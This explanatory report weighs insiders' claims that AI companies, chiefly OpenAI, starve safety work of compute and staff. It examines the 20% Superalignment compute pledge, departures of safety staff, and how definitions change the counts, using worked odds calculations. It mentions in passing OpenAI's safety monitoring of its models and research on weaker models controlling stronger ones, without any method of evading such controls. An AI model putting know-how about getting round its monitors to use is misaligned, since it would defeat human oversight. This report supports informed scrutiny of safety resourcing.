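# How far to trust insiders' claims that AI companies starve their safety work

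## What insiders allege about safety resources, and what makes a claim credible

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to keep those systems from causing harm. Some test new models for dangerous abilities before release, some monitor how customers use them, and some study how to control future systems more capable than today's. The best-known of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023, some insiders have alleged that safety work gets too few staff, too little time or too little compute (the computing power a company uses to train, run and study its models). In this report, an insider is a current or former employee, contractor or board member of the company the claim is about. A resource claim is a statement about how much staff, compute, money or time safety work received. Complaints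 about a company's culture or motives are not resource claims, though a resignation letter may contain both.

### What the companies publish

AI companies do not publish audited accounts of their safety spending, so an outsider who wants a figure has to ask for it, estimate it or listen to people who worked there. In March 2026 *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all declined to give staff numbers. At the columnist's request Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Three of the companies called the estimate too low but again gave no figure; xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that the count of 119 for its own staff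 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risk. Anthropic may well be right, because Glass.ai could see only what people post about themselves. But Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and people with vague job titles, so it may have counted some people it shouldn't have.

Money is a little easier to trace. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. The breakdown has no line for safety. Anthropic describes its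 compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The research organisation Epoch AI has sorted spending by Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, also with no category for safety.

Companies occasionally release figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an analysis of 17 September in which Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. This self-reported figure covers only one week and is a share of research compute, not of all compute. If research takes two thirds of all compute, roughly the minimum that Tom's Hardware derived for the first half of the year, the same work comes to about 4% of the total. In August, OpenAI gave a different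 kind of figure, for the extra compute its new monitoring uses, which Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This 20% is not comparable with the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised in 2023 for research on controlling very capable AI, because it measures computing added on top of other work rather than a share set aside for a research programme.

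Outside graders face the same shortage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated nine companies from public material and a voluntary survey, which five of them answered. It reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which was not one of the five. Missing evidence means less when a company answers neither surveys nor journalists. Research output is no better a guide. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong that estimates that share, opens by warning that the link between what it measures and what is of interest is doubtful. One reason, according to another post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, is that laboratories keep some safety work internal because publishing takes time, because the findings could help attackers, or to hold an advantage over competitors.

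Companies have arguments for disclosing little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that they sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and safeguard their most advanced models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the concern that a company might speed up if it sees a rival move more compute into internal AI research. Both arguments have much less force against confidential reports to a government. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such reports for the distribution of compute, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. It also rates researcher headcount and compute distribution as relatively straightforward for companies to track, so the records that could test an insider's claim either exist or would be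 easy to create. Public disclosure has meanwhile shrunk. The average company score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, with compute among the major gaps.

### Five kinds of allegation

Insiders' complaints about resources differ in how far a document could settle them.

| Allegation | Record that could settle it | What the record would leave open |
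|---|---|---|
| Safety work got a small share of compute, or less than the company promised | Usage logs for the company's chips, and the wording of the promise | Which jobs count as safety work |
| A safety team was small, or shrank | Payroll and organisation charts, by date | How to count people who do safety work part of the time |
| Testers had too few days before a release | The date testers got the model and the date it went on sale | How many days would have been enough |
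| Managers refused requests for chips, staff or delay | The request and the reply | Whether other teams fared any better |
| The company neglects safety in general | No single document | Nearly everything |

Of these allegations, the one about compute is the most likely to confuse, because speakers often cite a share without saying what it is a share of. A fifth of the chips a company owned on one date may be a small fraction of what it uses two years later. Anyone who alleges a broken promise about compute is therefore making two claims, one about how much the company provided and one about how much it had promised, and the second may depend on a few words in an announcement.

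General neglect is the most common complaint and the hardest to check. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. No payroll record or chip log could confirm or refute that sentence. It may be true and important, but Sharma does not claim in it that his team was short of anything. Other departures that the press groups with his concern resources even less. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, warned that advertising in ChatGPT would reward the company for making users dependent, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

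### The form a claim arrives in

A named resignation statement lets readers look up the speaker's job and how long they held it, but the speaker chooses every word and nobody asks follow-up questions. The contents of leaked documents do not depend on the leaker's memory. However, the leaker decides which pages to pass on, and a memo may record a proposal that management later dropped.

Readers of an anonymous interview cannot judge how well placed the speaker was. They have to rely on the reporter to have checked, so the newsroom's rules affect how credible the claim is. Witnesses who testify under oath can be punished for lying, and an opposing lawyer can question them on weak points. But they answer what the lawyers ask for the purposes of the lawsuit, and the lawyers may never ask how many chips a team had.

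Joint letters are easy to overrate. Forty signatures can mean that forty people know something, or that two people know it and the others find it plausible. Everyone who signs has to accept the text, so it tends to be general.

These forms have no fixed order of credibility. An anonymous engineer who shows a reporter the usage logs provides better evidence about compute than a former director who repeats under oath what someone said in casual conversation.

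### Weighing a claim in odds

The likelihood ratio is a measure of how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. To apply it, state the opinion as odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a company gave its safety team less than half the compute it had promised. A former member of the team then says so publicly, under her own name and with a figure. The reader guesses that such a statement would have a 30% chance of appearing if the shortfall were real and a 5% chance if it were not. The statement is therefore six times as likely if the shortfall is real, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 6:3, and the probability rises from 25% to about 67%.

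If she had said only that safety came second to products, the effect would be smaller, because people on well-supplied teams say that too. With guesses of 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to just 33%.

Suppose the company then denies the specific claim. Companies deny most damaging claims, true or false, so the reader might expect a denial 80% of the time if the shortfall is real and 90% if it is not. The ratio of those two figures is about 0.89, which lowers the probability that the shortfall is real from 67% to 64%. A denial with the usage logs attached would lower it much further.

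These inputs are invented, and nobody can measure them in a real case. One careful reader could put the first ratio at 3 and another at 10. The arithmetic is still useful because readers have to consider how often they would hear such a statement if it were false, which is easy to overlook when the speaker is impressive.

### What raises or lowers the weight

Direct access comes first, and what counts as direct access depends on the allegation. A researcher who asked for chips and was refused knows about the refusal, but may not know what share of all compute went to safety. Perhaps only the people who allocate the chips, some finance staff and a few executives are in a position to know that. Even Anthropic, which has all its own logs, gave its 6% figure as an estimate. When someone three levels below the executives states a company-wide percentage, it makes sense to ask where the number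 came from.

A claim that gives a figure, a date and a named team is riskier to invent than a vague one because a single document could expose it, so insiders are less likely to make such a claim if it is false. But in this industry, a company's failure to publish the true figure is poor evidence that the insider's is right, though people often take it that way. Three companies told the Bloomberg columnist that the staff estimate was too low and still gave no figure.

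Readers most often go wrong in judging whether sources are independent, meaning that their knowledge does not derive from one another or from a common account. A news report could truthfully cite "six people familiar with the matter" whether all six saw a company cut a team's compute or all six heard about it from the same colleague. Suppose a reader puts the chance of the cut at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and gives each source a likelihood ratio of 3. If all six saw the cut for themselves, the reader multiplies the odds by 3 six times, or by 729, and the probability rises to almost 99%. If they all heard about it from the same colleague, only his observation counts in full, and the probability rises to 25%. The other five add some evidence, since they know the colleague and thought his account worth repeating. If each of them adds a ratio of 1.1, the probability rises to about 35%.

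News coverage also makes one source look like several. Mint, Scripps News and The Decoder all reported Sharma's farewell, and someone who read all three articles in one week might feel that evidence was accumulating, although all three were about the same letter. People can also share a faulty instrument. Six engineers who read the same faulty usage dashboard would all honestly report the same error.

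Insiders who speak out can lose money, friends and future jobs, or be sued. Few people would risk that for a claim they knew to be untrue, so their willingness to speak is good evidence that they didn't make the claim up. It does little to rule out honest mistakes, because people have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out wrong. The same risks also keep people with accurate knowledge quiet, so silence from a company's staff is weak evidence that its safety teams have what they need.

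An insider may have joined a competitor or be suing the company, but more often the motive is conviction. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people may find any realistic budget too small, which is a reason to discount the word "starved" more than the figure next to it. The company and the employees who defend it have motives too, so statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. A firm trying to flatter itself probably wouldn't have announced 6%, for example, though Anthropic did choose the week and decide what counted as safety work. Selection bias also matters, because the people who leave and speak are not a random sample of those who know.

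The last kind of evidence is records made at the time. If a researcher filed a request for chips in March, before any quarrel, a falling-out in June can distort the researcher's memory of the request but not the request itself. Such records can still be slanted, because a team that wants more chips has good reason to make its shortage sound severe. The reply from whoever held the budget is usually better evidence than the request.

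### Honest reports and accurate ones

Most of these tests help to catch a liar, but a likelier problem with resource claims is a sincere person who saw only part of the company. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who wrote about OpenAI three weeks after leaving it, gave a more favourable picture than most who quit over safety. According to *Balancing Act*, which retold his account on the site The Vanguard, many staff worked on safety, including hate speech, bioweapons and self-harm, and most of the work went unpublished. A researcher on a small team that studied the control of future systems could have described the same company as one where hardly anyone worked on safety. Both could be telling the truth as they saw it, because they would be using "safety" for different work and each would know their own part of the company best.

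Insiders and companies can make conflicting claims about safety resources even when their figures are accurate. Imagine a company with 20,000 chips, 1,000 of which serve its one safety research team. A year later the company has 80,000 chips. The team has only 500 of them, and a product group uses 1,500 to monitor customers for misuse. A member of the team resigns and says that the company halved safety's compute, which is true of the only budget she ever saw. A spokesman answers that safety compute has doubled, which is true of the total, now 2,000 chips. An analyst with the full records would add that safety's share of the company's compute fell from 5% to 2.5%. All three are honest and have their figures right, so a reader can't settle the matter by deciding whom to trust without first asking which chips each of them counted.

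## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were to be Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024 both leaders had resigned, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and people close to its work were telling reporters that the team had never received the promised compute.

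OpenAI put its promise of 20% in writing, so outsiders can compare it with what insiders say the team received. The comparison is difficult because the two sides disagree about what the 20% was a share of and who was supposed to get it.

### What the announcement promised

OpenAI stated the 20% commitment twice in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a team and dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort", without naming a period. Further down, it gave the period as four years and the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than people.

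The phrase "secured to date" excludes compute that OpenAI acquired after July 2023. It doesn't specify whether "secured" covers only the chips OpenAI could use that day or also those it had on order, which could be a much larger number. It is also unclear how the 20% applies over the four years. OpenAI could set aside a fifth of those chips for the whole period, or treat the 20% as a fixed quantity of computing and hand it out in portions until July 2027.

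The announcement is clearer about who would get the compute. OpenAI promised it for work on aligning superintelligence. It called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem but expected "many teams to contribute", so it did not promise the team the whole 20%. It also wrote that the team's work was in addition to existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models like ChatGPT. A reader in July 2023 therefore had no reason to think that ordinary product safety would count towards the 20%.

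Leike used the same base three weeks later in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), where he spoke of 20% of the compute "secured so far". The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* also kept the July 2023 base. The South China Morning Post was less careful, writing of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include everything the company would acquire by 2027. Lawfare later described the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, with no date, and named the team as the recipient. Someone from the team described it in much the same way in May 2024, telling TechCrunch that OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of the company's compute, according to the report as OODA Loop carried it.

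### Leike's posts and the Fortune investigation

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024, a few days after Sutskever's departure. The headline of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, comes from his complaint about culture, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He made his claim about resources in another post, quoted in the forum timeline *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He wrote that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so its research was getting harder and harder to do.

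Few people were in a better position than Leike to know how much compute the team had, and he posted under his own name. But he said "sometimes", gave no figure and didn't mention the 20%. The head of a team that had received all the compute it was promised could have written the same thing, so the post alone is good evidence that the team wanted more compute but weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

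TechCrunch's source went further and said that managers often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, which blocked the team's work. The fullest account came on 21 May in Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, or losing equity under OpenAI's exit agreements.

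Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter, and that Superalignment got far less than the promised amount. Between budget rounds, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

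One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. This is awkward for both sides. The team can't have known exactly how far behind OpenAI was without having seen a schedule, and a company that intends to deliver a fixed amount over four years would normally tell the recipients when to expect it.

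The sources disagreed about the timing. Five of them said the trouble grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until its leaders fell out, whereas on the other account it never started to keep it. This disagreement makes the claims they had in common somewhat more credible, because people repeating an agreed story would probably have agreed on the dates too.

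Anyone close to a team of about 25 could know what chips it had and which requests managers refused. To say it got "nothing close to 20%", they needed only a rough idea of the company's total compute. If the team had 2%, someone who underestimated that total by a factor of five would still have put the team's share at 10%, well below 20%.

The refusals show that the team wanted more compute than it had, but not that its 25 people could have made good use of a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Kahn's article has no figures for other teams, and managers may have been turning down everyone's flex requests that winter because there were no spare chips. That would be a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI discriminated against safety research, but not to the charge that it broke its promise, since the purpose of setting compute aside is to keep it available when chips are scarce.

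In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on the problem, repeated the complaint under his own name. He told the US Senate in written testimony that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024), but he gave no figure. This description fits Leike better than Sutskever, who said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI and who, by Kahn's account, had not helped direct the team since November.

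### The 1–2% figure

Four people who had worked on or closely with the Superalignment team said that it actually had between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". These claims appeared in a 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passage.

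These four may include people who spoke to Fortune or TechCrunch two years earlier, so they are not necessarily new sources. The New Yorker did add a range, which is easier to disprove than "nothing close to 20%". The passage doesn't specify the date for "the company's compute" or whether the four were counting chips, hours or processing power.

That last question affects the complaint about old chips. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 2% of the chips, all of them old, has only about 0.7% of the computing power. But old chips alone don't break the promise, because OpenAI had promised a share of what it owned or had on order in July 2023, and some of that hardware would have looked dated by the following spring. Tech Brew, summarising the article, wrote that the team got its 1%–2% "on the oldest hardware", leaving out the word "most" and the fact that the detail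 came from one researcher.

The New Yorker also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The passage doesn't attribute this exchange to anyone. If Murati did say it, the remark is more damaging than the percentage. According to Kahn, she was one of the executives who decided on the team's requests, and she had no obvious reason to invent an admission that made her employer look bad. If she had expected OpenAI to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, she would have told Leike to wait. Her remark would also support the source who told Kahn that the team had been short of compute from the start.

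OpenAI's only reply in the passage is "OpenAI disputes this," which follows a sentence about the researchers' belief that the company was reserving better hardware for work that made money. As printed, the denial covers that belief but doesn't clearly extend to the 1–2%, the old cluster or Murati's remark. This doesn't amount to an admission that those claims are true, because OpenAI may have told the magazine more than the magazine printed.

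Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that some researchers stayed at OpenAI because of it. Mowshowitz is angriest that people made decisions based on an offer the company itself had proposed, then heard, when they asked for the compute, that the offer had never been realistic. His objection holds even if OpenAI technically still has time to deliver.

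### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment, but OpenAI's leaders had already responded to Leike's posts. Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and wrote that the company was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement that he and Altman had both signed, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

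They thanked Leike and said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of advanced AI, put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely, and adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing dangerous abilities in new models. They expected future systems to need much more safety work and accepted that this might delay releases. They also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". Neither the statement nor Altman's shorter post mentions compute. The omission is noticeable because Leike had publicly written that his team was struggling for it, but Fortune did not publish its more specific allegation until three days later.

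Two months later, five US senators began a letter of 22 July by asking whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, the actual percentage. They cited both the 2023 announcement and the Fortune article, but their question left out "secured to date" and referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. OpenAI could therefore say yes to a looser promise than the one it had made.

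Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. In the letter, Kwon described the promise as "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" for AI safety over "a multi-year period". He added that OpenAI had always meant it to cover "safety efforts happening across our company" rather than the work of one team. He wrote that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment, but in that passage he gave no percentage delivered so far and no steps towards delivering the rest.

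Altman made the same argument on X the next day. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) quotes him as saying that, "as we said last july", the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

The 2023 announcement supports part of this. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so critics who say it promised the whole 20% to the Superalignment team are overstating the text. But the announcement pledged the compute to "superintelligence alignment", and Altman and Kwon changed this to "safety". That makes the promise much easier to keep, because a company that sells a chatbot to the public has to use compute to filter and monitor it anyway. Altman also left out that the 20% was of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Taken literally, this omission makes the promise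 much harder to keep, but it was probably just careless.

After the resignations, OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm, according to The Information. There may be good scientific reasons for that, but it made it harder to work out how much compute had gone towards the pledge. There was no longer a separate Superalignment budget to check, and someone would have to decide which of the broader group's jobs counted as work on superintelligence.

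### A toy example

A hypothetical company shows how much the reading of "20%" affects the compute that safety work would receive. The company has 100 units of compute when it makes its promise, uses all 100 during the first year, and then triples its compute each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. Over four years it uses 4,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year. The rows below the first show how many unit-years safety work would receive under four readings of "20%".

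| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, for comparison | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
| A fifth of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original 100 units, held throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20 unit-years in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
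| 20 unit-years in all, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.5% |

Someone could describe every row as "20% of our compute", but the largest total is 40 times the smallest. The phrase "secured to date" rules out a fifth of each year's compute, which is how many journalists reported the promise. The other three readings fit the announcement, and together they match the possibilities that Kahn's source listed.

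The 2% in the third row is an average over four years, and it is low because the company uses so much compute in the fourth. Superalignment existed for only about ten months, all in the first year. On the same reading, it would have been due 20% of the company's compute at the start. After ten months it would still have been due about 8%, if the company's compute had grown smoothly towards three times its original size. A team with 1–2% of the compute would therefore have received less than it was due.

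Smooth growth affects the insiders' figure as well. After ten months the company would have about 250 units. A team with 2% of that would have 5 units, or 5% of the original 100, which is what the even spread requires. A team with 1% would have half as much. So the 1–2% figure is hard to reconcile with the even spread in the early months but just about compatible with it by the tenth. If most of the compute was due in the last year, the figure doesn't conflict with the promise.

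### Readings that the testimony rules out

If the insiders are telling the truth, Superalignment never had a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute, let alone a fifth of the growing total. Kahn's sources made their comparison with the July 2023 base, so later growth in OpenAI's compute can't explain the shortfall. The New Yorker's range alone would leave that explanation open, but only if compute had grown at least tenfold in ten months, so that 2% of the new total equalled 20% of the old. The evidence on this point is strong because it comes from people with direct knowledge, three newsrooms heard it, two former employees have made the general complaint under their own names, and OpenAI has never published a figure to contradict it.

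OpenAI's claim that it upholds the commitment could still be true in one of two ways. The first is that it delivers the compute late. The four years run until July 2027, and a company growing like the one in the example could provide all 20 unit-years in the fourth year using about 0.7% of that year's compute. This would satisfy the wording of the announcement, but it would help the researchers much less, because OpenAI had asked them to solve the problem within those same four years and they needed results from early experiments to plan later ones. Murati's reported remark is also evidence against OpenAI having had such a plan in 2023 or 2024.

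The second possibility is that other teams used the compute. The witnesses knew Superalignment's share but may have known little about what the rest of the company was running, so their testimony can't rule this out. But if OpenAI was to provide a fifth of its original compute in the first year and Superalignment had a tenth of that, keeping the promise would have required other teams to use nine times as much as Superalignment did on superintelligence alignment. It isn't obvious which teams those were, since OpenAI had moved researchers from its previous alignment team into the new one. The total is easier to reach if monitoring ChatGPT for misuse counts, which is why the change from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety" matters so much. Even then, 20% of all compute would be remarkably high compared with Anthropic's estimate of 6% of research compute for its own safety work.

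Most people who read the announcement in 2023 would have expected OpenAI to start providing a large amount of compute soon, mainly to the new team. Based on the evidence so far, OpenAI very probably didn't do that. It is less certain that OpenAI has broken the promise as written, because it never published the total from which the 20% would be calculated, a schedule, or a definition of the work that counts.

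### Records that would settle it

OpenAI could resolve most of the dispute from its own files. The planning papers for the July 2023 announcement should show how many chips OpenAI counted as "secured" and whether anyone drew up a schedule. A schedule written before the first complaint that left most of the compute to the fourth year would support the company's version better than anything it has said so far. If there was no schedule, Murati's reported remark would be easier to believe.

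The quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 would show the team's share directly. Ideally they would be in chip-hours and broken down by type of chip, which would also test the claim about the oldest cluster. An investigator would need every research team's flex requests, and the replies, to find out whether managers treated Superalignment worse than other teams. Any messages between Leike and Murati would show what she told him, or at least what he wrote to her about it at the time.

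The usage logs are not enough for the period since May 2024, because someone has to decide which jobs count as work on superintelligence alignment. An auditor would need a written rule for this, preferably one that OpenAI adopted before it knew what total the rule would produce. The senators asked for a percentage without specifying the base. It would be better to ask how many chip-hours OpenAI owed under its 2023 promise and how many it has provided since.

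## Counting safety staff at OpenAI and xAI

People are easier to count than chip-hours, and someone who worked with a small team can often name everyone on it. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said nearly half of the company's staff who worked on long-term AI safety had left. In early 2026 former employees of xAI said the company had almost no safety team. The main difficulty with both claims is deciding who counts as safety staff.

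### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By those figures, the company lost about 47% of these staff. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. AGI safety is research on preventing such systems from causing a catastrophe.

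The article doesn't explain how Kokotajlo counted. He had quit in April 2024, before several of the best-known departures, so he presumably learned of those from public announcements or from friends who still worked there. This isn't a serious weakness for such a small group, because Goldman names ten people who left, including Leike and two co-founders, Sutskever and John Schulman, so outsiders can check most of the 14 departures. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whose work Kokotajlo regarded as AGI safety. The Superalignment team alone had about 25 members, so he must have been strict about everyone else. Both of his numbers are approximate, and the loss would be 36% if 28 people had become 18, but 56% if 32 had become 14.

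As Goldman words it, the count follows one group of people over time, so it shows how many stayed but not whether OpenAI hired replacements. The article also gives no departure rate for other researchers, so it can't show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast. Kokotajlo attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he could not speak for all of them.

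OpenAI replied a day after the article appeared. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not dispute the figures or offer different ones.

Other writers soon stated the claim more broadly and with more certainty. In October 2024 Fortune published *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, in which Meyer (2024) wrote that it was clear that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. He didn't mention Kokotajlo, and his wording included people who worked on the safety of current products. A forum post, *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, changed Fortune's "nearly half" to "more than half". The post usefully adds that OpenAI's total staff had grown from 770 to 1,700 in about a year. If 30 of 770 people worked on AGI safety at the start and 16 of 1,700 at the end, their share fell from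 3.9% to 0.9%. That would be a larger proportional fall than the one in the headlines, but it assumes that OpenAI replaced nobody.

### Three definitions of safety staff

The number of safety staff at a company depends heavily on the definition. A narrow definition covers only researchers who study how to control future AI. A middle one adds everyone who works full time on the safety or misuse of current models, and a broad one adds anyone with some safety duties.

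| Group | People | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the control of future AI | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Staff who test models and build safeguards | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Content moderators and misuse investigators | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Security and policy staff | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Engineers who spend a tenth of their time on safety | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 1,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
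| **Total counted** | **2,000** | **40** | **200** | **700** |
| **Share of all staff** | | **2%** | **10%** | **35%** |

In the broad figure, an engineer who spends half a day a week on safety counts the same as a full-time researcher. If hours are counted instead, the 400 engineers amount to 40 full-time jobs and the broad share drops to 17%. If 20 of the 40 researchers on future AI resigned, the company would lose half of its safety staff on the narrow definition, a tenth on the middle one and about 3% on the broad one.

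Which definition to use depends on the danger in question. Content moderators do little to keep a future system under human control, but they matter a great deal to someone worried about sexual images of children. The groups also overlap. Goldman notes that AGI safety researchers devised some of the most effective ways to control today's models. Anthropic defended the broad definition when it told the columnist in Mint that safety was "not siloed into one function". This argument has some merit, because an engineer who builds a model can prevent problems that a separate team would find only later. But a company can credit almost any employee with a little safety work, and outsiders have no way to check.

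In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on the company's board, said that about 200 people there worked on safety. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the teams he described, which work on safeguards and evaluations, preparedness for severe risks, alignment, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations. This is close to the middle definition, so comparing Kolter's 200 with Kokotajlo's 16 doesn't show that AGI safety had recovered.

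OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart from The Information (Palazzolo, 2026). Kolter's 200 would be 4.4% of them. His figure also supports OpenAI's complaint that Glass.ai's estimate was too low. Excluding Anthropic, that estimate was 254 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If 200 of them worked at OpenAI, the other two companies would have had only 54 between them. More likely, Glass.ai missed many people at OpenAI.

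Safety staff could become a smaller share of OpenAI's workforce even if none of them left. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow to about 8,000 people, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. To keep that share at 4.4%, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff. If the number stayed at 200, the share would be 2.5%.

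### When a dissolved team means lost work

OpenAI has closed or rearranged several other safety teams since it dissolved Superalignment. TNW described "a pattern of disbandments", but a list of closed teams doesn't show how many people left. Kokotajlo himself said some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Kolter said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, a team that studied how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI.

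Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness until he resigned in October 2024, when he announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team, with its staff "distributed among other teams", as Meyer reported. The economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist and could be expected to continue their research. Brundage didn't specify where the others went, so "distributed" could mean either that they kept doing the same work under a new manager or that they stopped doing it.

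Reassignment ends the work when it is no longer anyone's main job. A team of six might be split among six product groups, with each member allowed half a day a week for their old subject. Payroll records would show no loss, but the company would have gone from six full-time jobs on the subject to the equivalent of 0.6. The work may stop altogether when the product groups get busy, because no manager is responsible for protecting it.

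Team names cause confusion too. In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and reassigned its six or seven members. The news report *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* sometimes calls this group "the Alignment team", which is also the name of a team that Kolter described as active three months later. A hurried reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had given up its technical alignment research.

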